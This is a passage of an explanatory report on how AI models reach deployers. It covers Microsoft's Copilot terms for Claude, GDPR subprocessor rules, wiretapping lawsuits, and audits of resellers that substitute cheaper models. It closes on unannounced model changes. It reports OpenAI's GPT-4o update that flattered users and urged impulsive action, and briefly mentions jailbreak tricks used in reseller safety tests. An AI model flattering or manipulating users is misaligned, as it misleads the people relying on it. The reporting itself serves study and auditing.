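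Safety filters have the opposite problem because too many companies may be running one. Microsoft puts a safety system in both the platform and the application. If an abusive message gets past both, each company can blame the other's filter. If one of them blocks a harmless complaint, the shop may not be able to find out which company's filter did it. A useful contract would specify who sets each filter, who can change it, and how quickly someone has to correct a mistake.

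### Claude in Copilot, September to December 2025

Copilot ran on OpenAI's models until 24 September 2025, when Microsoft (2025) added two Claude models. Customers could choose Claude in Researcher, which compiles reports from the web and from a company's own emails, chats and files, and in Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. An administrator had to switch on the Claude models first. Microsoft disclosed that the models were "hosted outside Microsoft-managed environments" and that Anthropic's terms applied.

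These terms replaced nearly everything Microsoft normally promised. In documentation from that autumn, Microsoft excluded Claude from its Product Terms, Data Processing Addendum, commitments on where data stays, audit requirements, service levels and copyright indemnity. Two employees could ask Researcher the same question under different contracts if only one of them had selected Claude.

Microsoft's disclosure was unusually plain, and a customer that read it had little to complain about. The risk was in statements customers had made earlier. If a law firm had told its clients "our office software operates under Microsoft's data protection terms," that statement would have become false when the firm's administrator enabled Claude. The lawyer using Researcher might never have seen the warning.

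### Anthropic becomes a subprocessor

On 7 January 2026 Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, a supplier that Microsoft brings in to handle its customers' data. Microsoft said that from then on its Product Terms, Data Protection Addendum and copyright indemnity would cover Claude in Copilot, and that Anthropic would work under Microsoft's oversight and contract. Microsoft also requires subprocessors to pass a security and privacy assessment before they start, and lets them use the data only to provide the service it hired them for.

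Data still left Azure, Microsoft's cloud, under the new contract, as Berry (2026) noted in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude*, an analyst report updated that June. Microsoft was therefore making promises to customers about work it was not doing itself. For most customers this was an improvement, because they could now take complaints about Anthropic's handling of their data to Microsoft, with which they already had a contract.

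Microsoft switched Claude on by default for most commercial customers outside Europe, but left it off in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which includes Norway and Switzerland. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) suggested this was probably because Anthropic processed the data in the United States. European customers that had already accepted Anthropic's terms had to opt in again under Microsoft's.

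Processing in the United States conflicted with the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process European customers' data within the EU and EFTA. This contractual promise goes further than the law requires and has a published list of exceptions. Microsoft added Anthropic's models to that list on the day Anthropic became a subprocessor. A European company that turned on Claude could no longer tell its customers, without qualification, that its office software kept their data in Europe.

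### Defaults that changed during 2026

In spring 2026 Microsoft introduced a separate setting for Claude in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, a notice to administrators, gave 4 May as the date and said processing would take place outside the EU Data Boundary. But in a 30 April notice about editing Word documents, Microsoft described Claude as off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK. According to Microsoft's documentation from June, the setting for the three programs was on for European organisations that had opened their accounts after 25 March, and older customers should check their notices for their default.

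Suppose the furniture shop is in Rotterdam and opened its Microsoft account in April 2026. That summer, an employee asks Copilot in Excel to sort a list of complaints that includes names and addresses. If Copilot uses Claude, the shoppers' data leaves the boundary, although nobody at the shop chose Anthropic. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, required an opt-in, which gave someone a reason to read the terms.

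Lamanna (2026), the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, announced on 5 November that Microsoft would process Claude requests from the EU and EFTA within the EU Data Boundary by the end of the year. In the announcement, *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, he described Claude as "disabled by default" in those countries and did not mention that this was about to change. He also did not specify whether Microsoft or Anthropic would run the machines.

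Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would enable Claude on 9 December for every EU and EFTA customer that had not made a choice. Microsoft will leave it off for customers that have explicitly disabled it. erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) pointed out that Microsoft is also retiring the option that limited Claude to the office programs. Customers that had picked this option will move to "All users" unless they choose something else before 9 December, so an administrator who deliberately limited Claude's use could end up allowing it without that limit.

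Constantin (2026), in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, citing The Register, reported that British customers would get Claude by default but that Anthropic would process their data in the United States, since the UK is outside the EU Data Boundary.

| Arrangement | Whose terms apply | Where the processing happens | Default in the EU and EFTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Copilot, from September 2025 | Anthropic's | Outside Microsoft's environments | Off |
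| Claude in Copilot, from 7 January 2026 | Microsoft's | Outside the EU Data Boundary | Off |
| Claude in certain office programs, from spring 2026 | Microsoft's | Outside the EU Data Boundary | On for newer customers |
| Claude in Copilot, planned from 9 December 2026 | Microsoft's | Moving inside the EU Data Boundary | On unless the customer has chosen otherwise |
| Models with data retention, such as Fable 5 | Anthropic's | Anthropic stores the data | Off |

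The last row shows a return to the September 2025 arrangement for the most capable models. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applies to these models, so Microsoft treats Anthropic as an "independent data processor" for them rather than as its subprocessor. Customers have to enable them separately. Once an administrator does, a user who switches from an ordinary Claude model to Fable 5 also switches from Microsoft's data terms to Anthropic's.

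The two companies divide the work differently again on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for companies that build their own AI products. Microsoft manages the connection for incoming requests, and its data protection terms cover that part. A customer asking about Claude on the Microsoft Learn forum in April 2026 summarised the rest of the documentation, writing that Anthropic was the processor for prompts and answers and ran the models on infrastructure it managed. Microsoft's terms covered the furniture shop's own staff, who used Claude in Copilot. If the shop's software supplier had built its assistant on Foundry, however, the supplier would have needed to read Anthropic's terms.

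A customer also cannot assume that only one supplier handled a request. Microsoft says Researcher can draft a report with one model and improve it with a second. Copilot Cowork, which carries out tasks across several office programs, uses Anthropic's models.

### What European law requires along the chain

The label "subprocessor" has legal consequences under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. When the Rotterdam shop puts its complaints into Excel, it is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data. Microsoft is its processor, and Anthropic is the subprocessor.

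Microsoft may not bring in Anthropic without the shop's written authorisation. The shop can approve a particular company, or it can give a general authorisation in advance. Large cloud companies rely on the general kind, since they could not run one service for millions of customers if each had to approve every supplier. Under a general authorisation, Microsoft has to tell the shop about any planned addition or replacement and give it a chance to object. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, has advised that the processor must actively draw attention to the change. If the shop does not object in time, that can count as consent.

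In its February 2025 subprocessor list, Microsoft promised to send European administrators of its office software automatic notices of changes. If the shop's administrator is a part-time bookkeeper who ignores these notices, the shop has probably still authorised Anthropic. It may also need to update what it tells shoppers about who receives their data and whether the data leaves Europe.

Article 28 also requires Microsoft to bind Anthropic by contract to the same data-protection obligations that Microsoft owes the shop. The wording can differ, as long as the protection is the same in substance. For example, if Microsoft has to delete the shop's data when the contract ends, Anthropic must have an equivalent duty.

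If Anthropic fails to meet those duties, Microsoft "shall remain fully liable" to the shop for Anthropic's performance. The shop doesn't have to show that Microsoft chose or supervised Anthropic badly, and it doesn't need a contract with Anthropic. Microsoft cannot cite a chart of responsibilities to send the shop to Anthropic instead.

The software company behind the shop's customer-service assistant is in the same position as Microsoft. As the shop's processor, it answers to the shop if its host mishandles the messages, even though the software company's claim against the host may be capped at a year's fees. Article 28 doesn't settle whether the software company can cap its own liability to the shop. The rule also covers only data-protection duties, so if the assistant invents a discount, the shop has to rely on its contract or on general law.

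Microsoft is fully liable for a model provider only while that provider is its subprocessor. For Fable 5 in Copilot, the shop would have to negotiate a contract directly with Anthropic, and Microsoft would have no Article 28 duty to answer for what Anthropic does with the stored data.

Calling Anthropic an independent processor may not settle its legal role either. Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides why and how to use personal data counts as a controller for that use. Anthropic keeps these prompts to detect misuse of its models, under a policy it wrote, so a customer could argue that Anthropic is a controller of the stored copy. Anthropic could reply that the customer agreed to the retention, and that monitoring for misuse is part of providing the service safely. The customer still has a reasonable argument, because it had no use for the copy and could not get the model without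 agreeing to the retention.

### How far down the customer has to look

A controller cannot simply leave the rest of the supply chain to its processor. Denmark's data-protection authority asked the EDPB how much a controller has to know about its suppliers' suppliers, and the board replied in *Opinion 22/2024*, adopted in October 2024.

The EDPB says a controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and subprocessor readily available at all times, however low the risk and however long the chain. The processor should supply these details unprompted and keep them up to date. For the shop, this means having them for Anthropic and for any company Anthropic uses to handle the data. The EDPB in effect expects controllers to see past what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon.

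The board allows more flexibility on checking. A controller always has to verify that its processors and subprocessors offer sufficient guarantees of protection, but how thoroughly it must check depends on the risk. It can start from the information its processor gives it, and should investigate further if that information looks incomplete or wrong. A hospital putting patient records into Copilot would have to check more thoroughly than a shop putting in a list of late sofa deliveries. The controller doesn't have to collect every contract between its suppliers. It should decide case by case whether it needs to see one, for instance because it doubts that the supplier passed its obligations on to a subprocessor.

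When a subprocessor sends data outside the European Economic Area, the controller is still responsible, even if it did not arrange the transfer. It should be able to show a regulator the legal basis for the transfer and an assessment of the destination country's laws. The processor normally prepares these documents, but the controller has to review them. A European customer that used Claude in Copilot before the move into the EU Data Boundary should have had these documents for the United States. If the shop in Rotterdam never noticed the default, it almost certainly didn't ask for them.

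The board also considered contracts in which the processor promises to follow the customer's instructions "unless required to do so by law or binding order of a governmental body". Article 28 allows an exception only for EU or member state law. The board did not treat the broader wording as a breach in itself, but thought it unlikely to be enough on its own for data held outside the European Economic Area. OpenAI's promise to delete its API logs had an exception of this kind.

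An EDPB opinion guides regulators but doesn't bind courts, and this one is demanding for a small business. Microsoft's subprocessor list of February 2025, which predates Anthropic's addition, ran to 13 pages and included dozens of firms that supply contract staff. The shop can save the list and subscribe to updates, but it has no practical way to check whether an engineering contractor in Bangalore offers sufficient guarantees. It can still read the entries for the AI features it uses and turn off any features it isn't prepared to explain to a shopper.

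### Ambriz v. Google

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 28, but a supplier's relationship to the company it serves can matter under California's wiretapping law. Section 631 of the 1967 California Invasion of Privacy Act forbids anyone to read or learn the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of everyone involved. A party to a call does not violate the section by listening to it. Whether an AI supplier breaks the law by listening to a customer-service call can therefore depend on whether the court treats it as part of the company the customer phoned or as an outsider.

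Judges had developed two tests. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal court in California compared the supplier to a tape recorder. A company may record its own conversations, so it may also hire someone to provide the recorder, as long as the supplier doesn't use the recordings for itself. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), Judge Charles Breyer of the same court asked instead whether the supplier was capable of using the conversations for its own purposes. He reasoned that the statute separately prohibits reading a message and using what one has learned from it, so a court should not require proof of use to find unlawful reading.

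*Ambriz v. Google* (2025) applied these tests to an AI service. The plaintiffs had phoned companies including Verizon, Hulu and Home Depot. They alleged that Google's call-centre software had listened to the calls without their consent, transcribed them and suggested replies to the human agents. Google argued that it was only a tool its business customers used. It pointed to contract terms that barred it from training its models on their data without permission.

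Judge Rita Lin adopted the capability test in February 2025 and refused to dismiss the case. The plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls to improve its AI models. That capability was enough to treat Google as a third party, even though it needed permission to use the calls that way. Lin had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so the ruling is not evidence that Google trained any model on the calls.

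The main protection a model provider offers deployers is a promise not to train. Under the capability test, that promise may not stop a caller from suing the provider. The caller can also sue the deployer, since section 631 covers anyone who helps or employs the eavesdropper. The statute allows $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss, so a few thousand calls could threaten a small company.

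The capability test may also, oddly, treat a supplier that keeps its word like one that doesn't, because almost any supplier that processes speech on its own servers could technically store it and learn from it. In the test's favour, callers cannot see the contract or check whether the supplier follows it, and a supplier has a real defence if it has designed its system so that it cannot reuse the calls. A court could reduce the oddity by counting an enforceable ban on reuse as a limit on capability, at least where the deployer has no power to lift the ban.

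In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (August 2025), Judge Susan Illston applied the capability test. Eliza Taylor had phoned a Domino's to order pizza, and ConverseNow's AI assistant took her order, address and card details. Illston let the wiretapping claim proceed because Taylor had alleged that ConverseNow could use callers' data to improve its own products. ConverseNow's published privacy policy supported that allegation. A supplier's general policy, which may have been written for a different service, can therefore become evidence against both the supplier and the business that hired it.

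Other courts have stopped similar claims without rejecting the test. Breyer, who had written the *Javier* decision, ruled for the defendants in *Torres v. Prudential Financial* (April 2025) because there was no evidence that the supplier had read website visitors' answers in transit. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (July 2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, ended a case about a shoe company's chat service that ran on Salesforce's software. The court found no evidence that Salesforce had read the messages in transit and did not choose between the tests. In a separate opinion, Judge Jay Bybee argued that this part of section 631 covers telephone calls, not internet messages.

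These rulings make a claim about a website's text assistant harder to win, although a supplier whose model answers messages as they arrive will find it difficult to deny that it processes their contents. The rulings are less helpful to defendants when an AI model transcribes phone calls live. The deployer's safest course is then to tell callers at the start that an outside company's AI is transcribing the call, and to offer them another way to get help.

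## Resellers: whether the named model is the one that answers

The European rules on subprocessors assume that a deployer can find out who its suppliers are. Some resellers of model access don't reveal their own names, let alone where they send a customer's requests. A deployer that buys from one may tell its customers that they are using GPT-5 when the reseller has swapped in a much cheaper model, a practice researchers call model substitution. Cursor's undisclosed base model was discovered because its name appeared in a request, but a reseller can label its replies with the name of whatever model the customer ordered.

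### The audit of unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audits "shadow APIs". These services sell access to models such as GPT-5 through their own accounts, don't publish where they send requests, and serve countries that the model provider excludes.

To find shadow APIs, the researchers started with papers from two 2024 AI conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 used language models through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched public code on GitHub for the web addresses of those shadow APIs, added any new ones they found, and repeated the search until it turned up no more. This gave them 17 services and 187 papers that used them, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time of writing.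 Because the search started from academic papers, it may have missed resellers that commercial deployers use.

The researchers then tested three popular services, which they call A, E and H. They requested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek through each service, for a total of 24 endpoints (the addresses where software sends requests for a particular model). They sent each endpoint a few crafted questions and used a program called LLMmap to compare the answers with its records of known models. At 11 endpoints, or 45.83%, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model only loosely.

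Some of these mismatches look like downgrades. The model that reseller H sold as GPT-4o mini answered like Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. But four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller has little reason to supply more than the customer paid for, so the program may have misidentified some of those four.

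What resellers A and E sold as GPT-5 matched the small GLM-4-9B, but it scored only about 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics exam. GLM-4-9B could hardly have scored that high, so the match is better evidence that the resellers' service differed from the official one than of which model answered.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the program on six endpoints they had built themselves. It was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false flag, so error alone is unlikely to explain 11 flags. The researchers caution that a fingerprint can support a claim about a model's identity but not prove it, and that it doesn't show what the reseller intended. Their endpoint findings cover only these three services, not the other 14.

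### The right model with the wrong answers

The largest drop in accuracy happened at endpoints where LLMmap recognised the right model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. On a legal reasoning test, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers than through the official API.

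Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The three scores were within a point of each other, so a shared cause, such as a common upstream supplier, seems more likely than three separate decisions. The test results aren't enough to confirm this. If the deployer of a medical product had checked only the model's identity, it would have approved a service that got most of the questions wrong.

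Models seemed safer through resellers than through the official API in some tests and less safe in others. The researchers used known tricks to get models to answer harmful requests, and another model rated how harmful the answers were from 0 to 1. Against a trick that reverses the characters in a request, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API but 0.67 to 0.68 through the resellers, so it looked safer than it was. On a different trick, GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 through reseller A, double the official 0.02, though both scores are tiny. A deployer that runs its safety tests through a reseller and then moves to the official API can't rely on the results.

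Resellers of newer models have similar problems. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 services selling GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten that charged less than the official price gave answers that differed detectably from the official ones for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so a low price is a warning sign but not a reliable one. In the earlier audit, price did not predict the loss of accuracy.

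When Wu and colleagues retested 35 reseller-model combinations 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that customers pay for) than the official API did for identical requests. At one of them, account records confirmed that the customer paid for the extra tokens.

### How a buyer can test a model's identity

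To test a reseller, the buyer sends the same questions to the reseller and to a service it trusts to run the named model, usually the model provider's own API. The buyer then checks whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. One odd reply is weak evidence, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The test is difficult for customers who went to a reseller because they couldn't get official access.

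Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed a cheap version of this test. It asks the model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have habits when they make such choices, and the habits differ from one model to another. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the trusted source five such questions, 1,000 times each, and count the answers.
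2. Ask the reseller the same questions 50 times each, with the same settings.
3. For each question, calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both services run the same model.
4. Combine the five p-values into one, and flag the reseller if the result is 0.05 or lower.

Suppose the trusted source picks the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies, and the reseller picks it in 15 of 50. Together they picked it 615 times in 1,050, or 58.6%. If both ran the same model, the reseller should have picked it about 29 times. The test squares each difference between an actual and an expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds the results. The total is 17.7, which two copies of the same model would reach in about 3 of 100,000 tests.

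The fourth step needs care because some questions can't distinguish a particular pair of models. If four questions give p-values of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, their average is 0.4, which wouldn't raise suspicion. Miao and colleagues instead convert each p-value *p* to tan[π(0.5 − *p*)], average the results, and convert the average back. In this example the combined p-value is 0.005, so the one informative question still flags the reseller. This also helps if the reseller recognises some of the questions and sends only those to the real model.

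The researchers tried every pairing of 16 models. For the four they studied in detail, 250 requests gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and collecting the reference answers cost at most 96 cents.

The buyer should repeat the test, because a reseller can change models at any time. But with a threshold of 0.05, an honest reseller will fail about one test in 20, so weekly testing would produce two or three false alarms a year. After a failed test, the buyer should test again with a stricter threshold before accusing the reseller.

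Even if a service repeatedly fails a test, that doesn't prove the reseller has substituted another model. Miao and colleagues found that small changes in settings could make an unchanged model fail. *CertClaim* (2026) criticizes several other tests on the same grounds, because they compare a service with the model in only one configuration.

### Compressed models, partial substitution and evasion

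A completely different model is the easiest substitute to detect. A host can also save money by compressing the right model, storing its numbers with fewer bits (quantisation), which barely changes the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained programs to distinguish compressed models from the originals by their writing, and the programs did no better than chance. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its compressed version scored 77.8%. Asking the model for its name doesn't help either, since it can usually give only its family and maker, and a hidden instruction can make it give another name.

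A two-sample test is a statistical comparison of two sets of data. One version for language models compares whole replies instead of choices from a list. It measures how similar replies are within each set and between the sets, then shuffles the replies many times to see how large a difference chance can produce. Cai and colleagues measured its power, the probability that it detects a real difference. For smaller models, the power was below 20% even when every reply came from a compressed copy. It was higher for larger models, but when only a fifth of the replies came from the compressed copy, the test flagged the service no more often than it would flag a service that used only the original model.

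*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares the service with a copy of the model that the buyer runs. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the buyer collects one reply from the service and 100 from its own copy. It scores every reply by how highly its copy ranks each token (roughly, a word) among the likely next tokens, then finds the position of the service's score among the other 100. If the models are the same, these positions should spread evenly from bottom to top over the 100 prompts, so bunching shows that something is different.

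Zhu and colleagues report the test's power averaged over every substitution rate from none to all:

| What the service did | Rank-based test | Two-sample test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compressed Llama 3.2 3B to 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Compressed Mistral 7B to 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Compressed Gemma 2 9B to 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Compressed any of the three to 8 bits | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |
| Added hidden instructions to ignore safety rules | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

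The averages include rates near zero, where no test could do well, so 0.64 is better than it looks. But neither test is much good at detecting 8-bit compression. The rank-based test also works only for models the buyer can download, which excludes GPT and Claude.

A reseller can also use the cheap model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) calls this the hard and economically relevant case, because the reseller saves money while most replies still come from the named model. If the reseller switches models on 5% of requests, a sample of 250 replies will contain only about 12 or 13 from the cheap model.

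*KBF* (2026) fingerprints a model by which facts at the edge of its knowledge it gets right and wrong, a pattern that differs between models. In simulations, the method detected 95% of cases where the reseller sent 15% of requests to a different model, at a cost of about $0.67 per audit for GPT-6 Astra. This looks much better than Cai and colleagues' result, but *KBF* mainly addresses budget models replacing flagship ones, which differ more than a model and its compressed copy do.

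All these tests are weaker against a reseller that recognises them and sends the test questions to the real model. The rank-based test is harder to recognise because its prompts resemble those of ordinary users, but Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a reseller that knew the method. A buyer can improve its chances of catching a substitution by mixing test questions into its normal traffic and changing them often.

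### What trusted hardware could prove

Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change. Nvidia's recent AI chips support this. The host loads the model and the software that runs it into the protected area. The hardware then produces a measurement, a short code that would be different if anyone had altered the contents, and signs it with a key that the operator cannot copy. The buyer compares this code with the one for the genuine model. If they match, the buyer knows what is running without having to trust the host, but still has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

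Cai and colleagues found that the protection slowed the system only modestly. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected system produced about 3% less text per second, and the first word took 16% longer to arrive.

Getting everyone to cooperate is harder. The host needs the right chips, and must let outsiders inspect its software and offer customers the signed measurements. Somebody also has to publish the code for the genuine model. A reseller that only forwards requests to OpenAI has no model to measure, so OpenAI would have to sign its replies and the reseller would have to pass the signatures on. Without the signatures, the reseller could edit a genuine answer before the customer receives it.

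*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes checking the computation mathematically while keeping the model secret, which would suit companies that don't publish their models. The method assumes that a dishonest host cheats on at least 10% of requests, so it might miss one that cheats less often.

### Honest hosts that run the same model differently

Many companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An authorised host of such a model chooses how far to compress it, how much randomness to allow and which software to use, and these choices affect quality. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B and found that the best scored 9.5 points higher than the worst on a mathematics exam. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts' listed prices varied less than their speed, error handling and limits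 on the length of a request.

Moonshot AI publishes comparisons of the companies that host its Kimi models. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sent each host a set of 4,000 requests and examined the tool calls, which are the model's instructions to other software, such as "look up order 4417". It counted how many followed the required format. These are some of its results from 15 November 2025:

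| Who ran the model | Valid tool calls, Kimi K2 0905 | Valid tool calls, Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |
| vLLM, free software that many hosts use | 76.0% | 87.2% |

If more than a quarter of an assistant's order lookups fail, customers will notice. But the results don't suggest fraud. With the older model, the standard vLLM software did almost as badly as Together, although nobody was trying to cheat. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer called their own first attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM "broken". Moonshot AI advised hosts to update their software and force the output into the right format.

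Moonshot AI also checked whether each host's model decided to use a tool on the same occasions as the official one. It first measured how closely its own API agreed with itself. For K2 Thinking the average score was only 76%, so Moonshot AI accepted any host above 73%. Two hosts fell short, one by less than a point. Moonshot AI has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard. However, it published half of the test questions so others can repeat the work.

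Moonshot AI released a newer version of its tests with the Kimi K2.6 model. It adds tests of images, long answers and programming, and takes about 15 hours on two large servers, which is too much for most deployers to run themselves. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the complaints about quality to incorrect randomness settings. Moonshot promised to publish a table of hosts' results.

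Whether a difference between hosts is dishonest depends on what the host told its customers. In late November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis listed one host's version of Kimi K2.6 as "DeepInfra (FP4)". "FP4" means that the model uses 4-bit numbers, so a buyer who sees that label has no grounds to complain about the compression. A host that promises the original precision and then compresses the model has made a false statement, and if it did so knowingly, that is fraud. If the host promised only "Kimi K2.6", the buyer has a weaker case, because the name doesn't specify how many bits the host must use. A host that sells "GPT-4o mini" but serves a model made by Alibaba has made a false statement on any reading of the name.

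### What a deployer has to answer for

Suppose the furniture shop's software supplier promised that its assistant runs on GPT-5, but bought access from a reseller that used a cheaper model. If the promise was a warranty, the supplier is in breach even though the reseller deceived it too. The supplier could try to recover its loss from the reseller, but may not be able to find anyone to sue.

If the shop claims misrepresentation instead, the deployer's defence depends on whether it had good grounds for believing the reseller. The warning signs Zhang and colleagues list are easy to check before buying: no registered company, no published terms, no explanation of where requests go, and payment to an individual's account. A deployer that ignored all of these would have a poor defence. It could also have asked OpenAI whether the reseller had permission to sell access.

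Cheap tests make the defence harder still, because English courts and the FTC both consider how easily a seller could have checked a claim. A deployer would struggle to argue that a five-cent test was too expensive, although a court might accept that a small company didn't know the test existed.

The supplier's promises about data would be doubtful even if the reseller used the real GPT-5. Like any host, the reseller can read and keep every message, and OpenAI makes its promise not to train on them to the account holder, which is the reseller. In Europe, the shop would also need to identify the reseller as a company that handles its shoppers' data, but most of the 17 shadow APIs don't reveal who runs them.

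A deployer that buys Claude from AWS is in a much better position because it has a contract with an identifiable company and documentation that names the model. Those should be reasonable grounds for repeating the name to customers. Expecting a small deployer to run statistical tests on every authorised host would be excessive. But a deployer using an open-weight model should ask the host in writing how much it compresses the model, how long a request it accepts, and whether it ever switches to a backup model.

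Every deployer should also test the service on its own task, and test more thoroughly where mistakes could hurt someone. For a medical product, 100 exam questions sent to both the reseller and the official API would almost certainly have exposed a fall from 84% to 37%. The furniture company could use 100 old customer questions with known answers.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that buyers who cannot verify a service in other ways run short checks every day or every few thousand requests and keep the raw replies. Dated records would help a deployer show that it had good grounds for its claim at the time. They could also count against it, because a deployer that sees repeated failures and still advertises GPT-5 can no longer say that the reseller fooled it.

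## Model behaviour that changed without notice

A deployer that buys directly from the model provider can be fairly sure it is getting the genuine model, but not that the model will behave the same way next month. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported changes that made their models worse and that their own tests missed. For safety reasons, OpenAI has also sent some users' requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic built a system to weaken certain answers without telling the user. In most of these cases, the customer kept selecting the same model name.

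### GPT-4o starts to flatter its users

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to a new version of its GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI knew there was a problem, and late that night it added instructions to ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

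OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward during training, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The automated tests before launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and launched, a decision it later called wrong. None of the launch tests measured flattery, even though OpenAI's published rules for the model discourage it. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's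 models.

OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT and names no API model, so a deployer has to work out whether it was affected from the model name it was using. At the time, OpenAI offered "chatgpt-4o-latest", an alias (a name that the model provider can point to a new version at any time) that followed the version in ChatGPT. Deployers that used it probably got the flattering model too, but without the emergency instructions, which OpenAI had put in ChatGPT's system prompt. A deployer that used "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" should have noticed no change, because that name refers to a snapshot, a fixed and dated version. The name "gpt-4o" was also an alias, but it pointed to the same snapshot. OpenAI withdrew "chatgpt-4o-latest" from the API in February 2026.

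A flattering assistant could cost the furniture shop money. If a shopper writes "I'm sure you owe me a refund for the delay", a model that tends to agree with users may confirm it, and by the reasoning in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* the shop would be responsible for that reply.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in the systems that run the models.

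The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work between servers, which made the fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users were affected far more than the average user.

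Customers of the cloud hosts were less affected. On Amazon Bedrock the misrouted share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. Two deployers could therefore have made the same promise about the same model and had different results, depending on where they bought it. The Bedrock figure also shows that buying through a host doesn't fully protect a deployer from the model provider's mistakes.

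The other two faults, which did not reach the cloud hosts' customers, interfered with how the servers picked each next word. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other could exclude the most likely word.

On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found the causes. It gave several reasons for the delay. The complaints looked random because each fault produced different symptoms at a different rate, and Claude ran on three kinds of hardware. Anthropic's tests were noisy and missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users had not reported. A deployer that insists on zero data retention makes such an investigation harder, so it has good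 reason to keep its own test records.

In the same account, Anthropic stated that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. That can be true even if quality falls for another reason, so a deployer shouldn't turn it into a promise that answers will stay equally good.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Claude Code's users complained again the following March. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to three changes in the software around the model:

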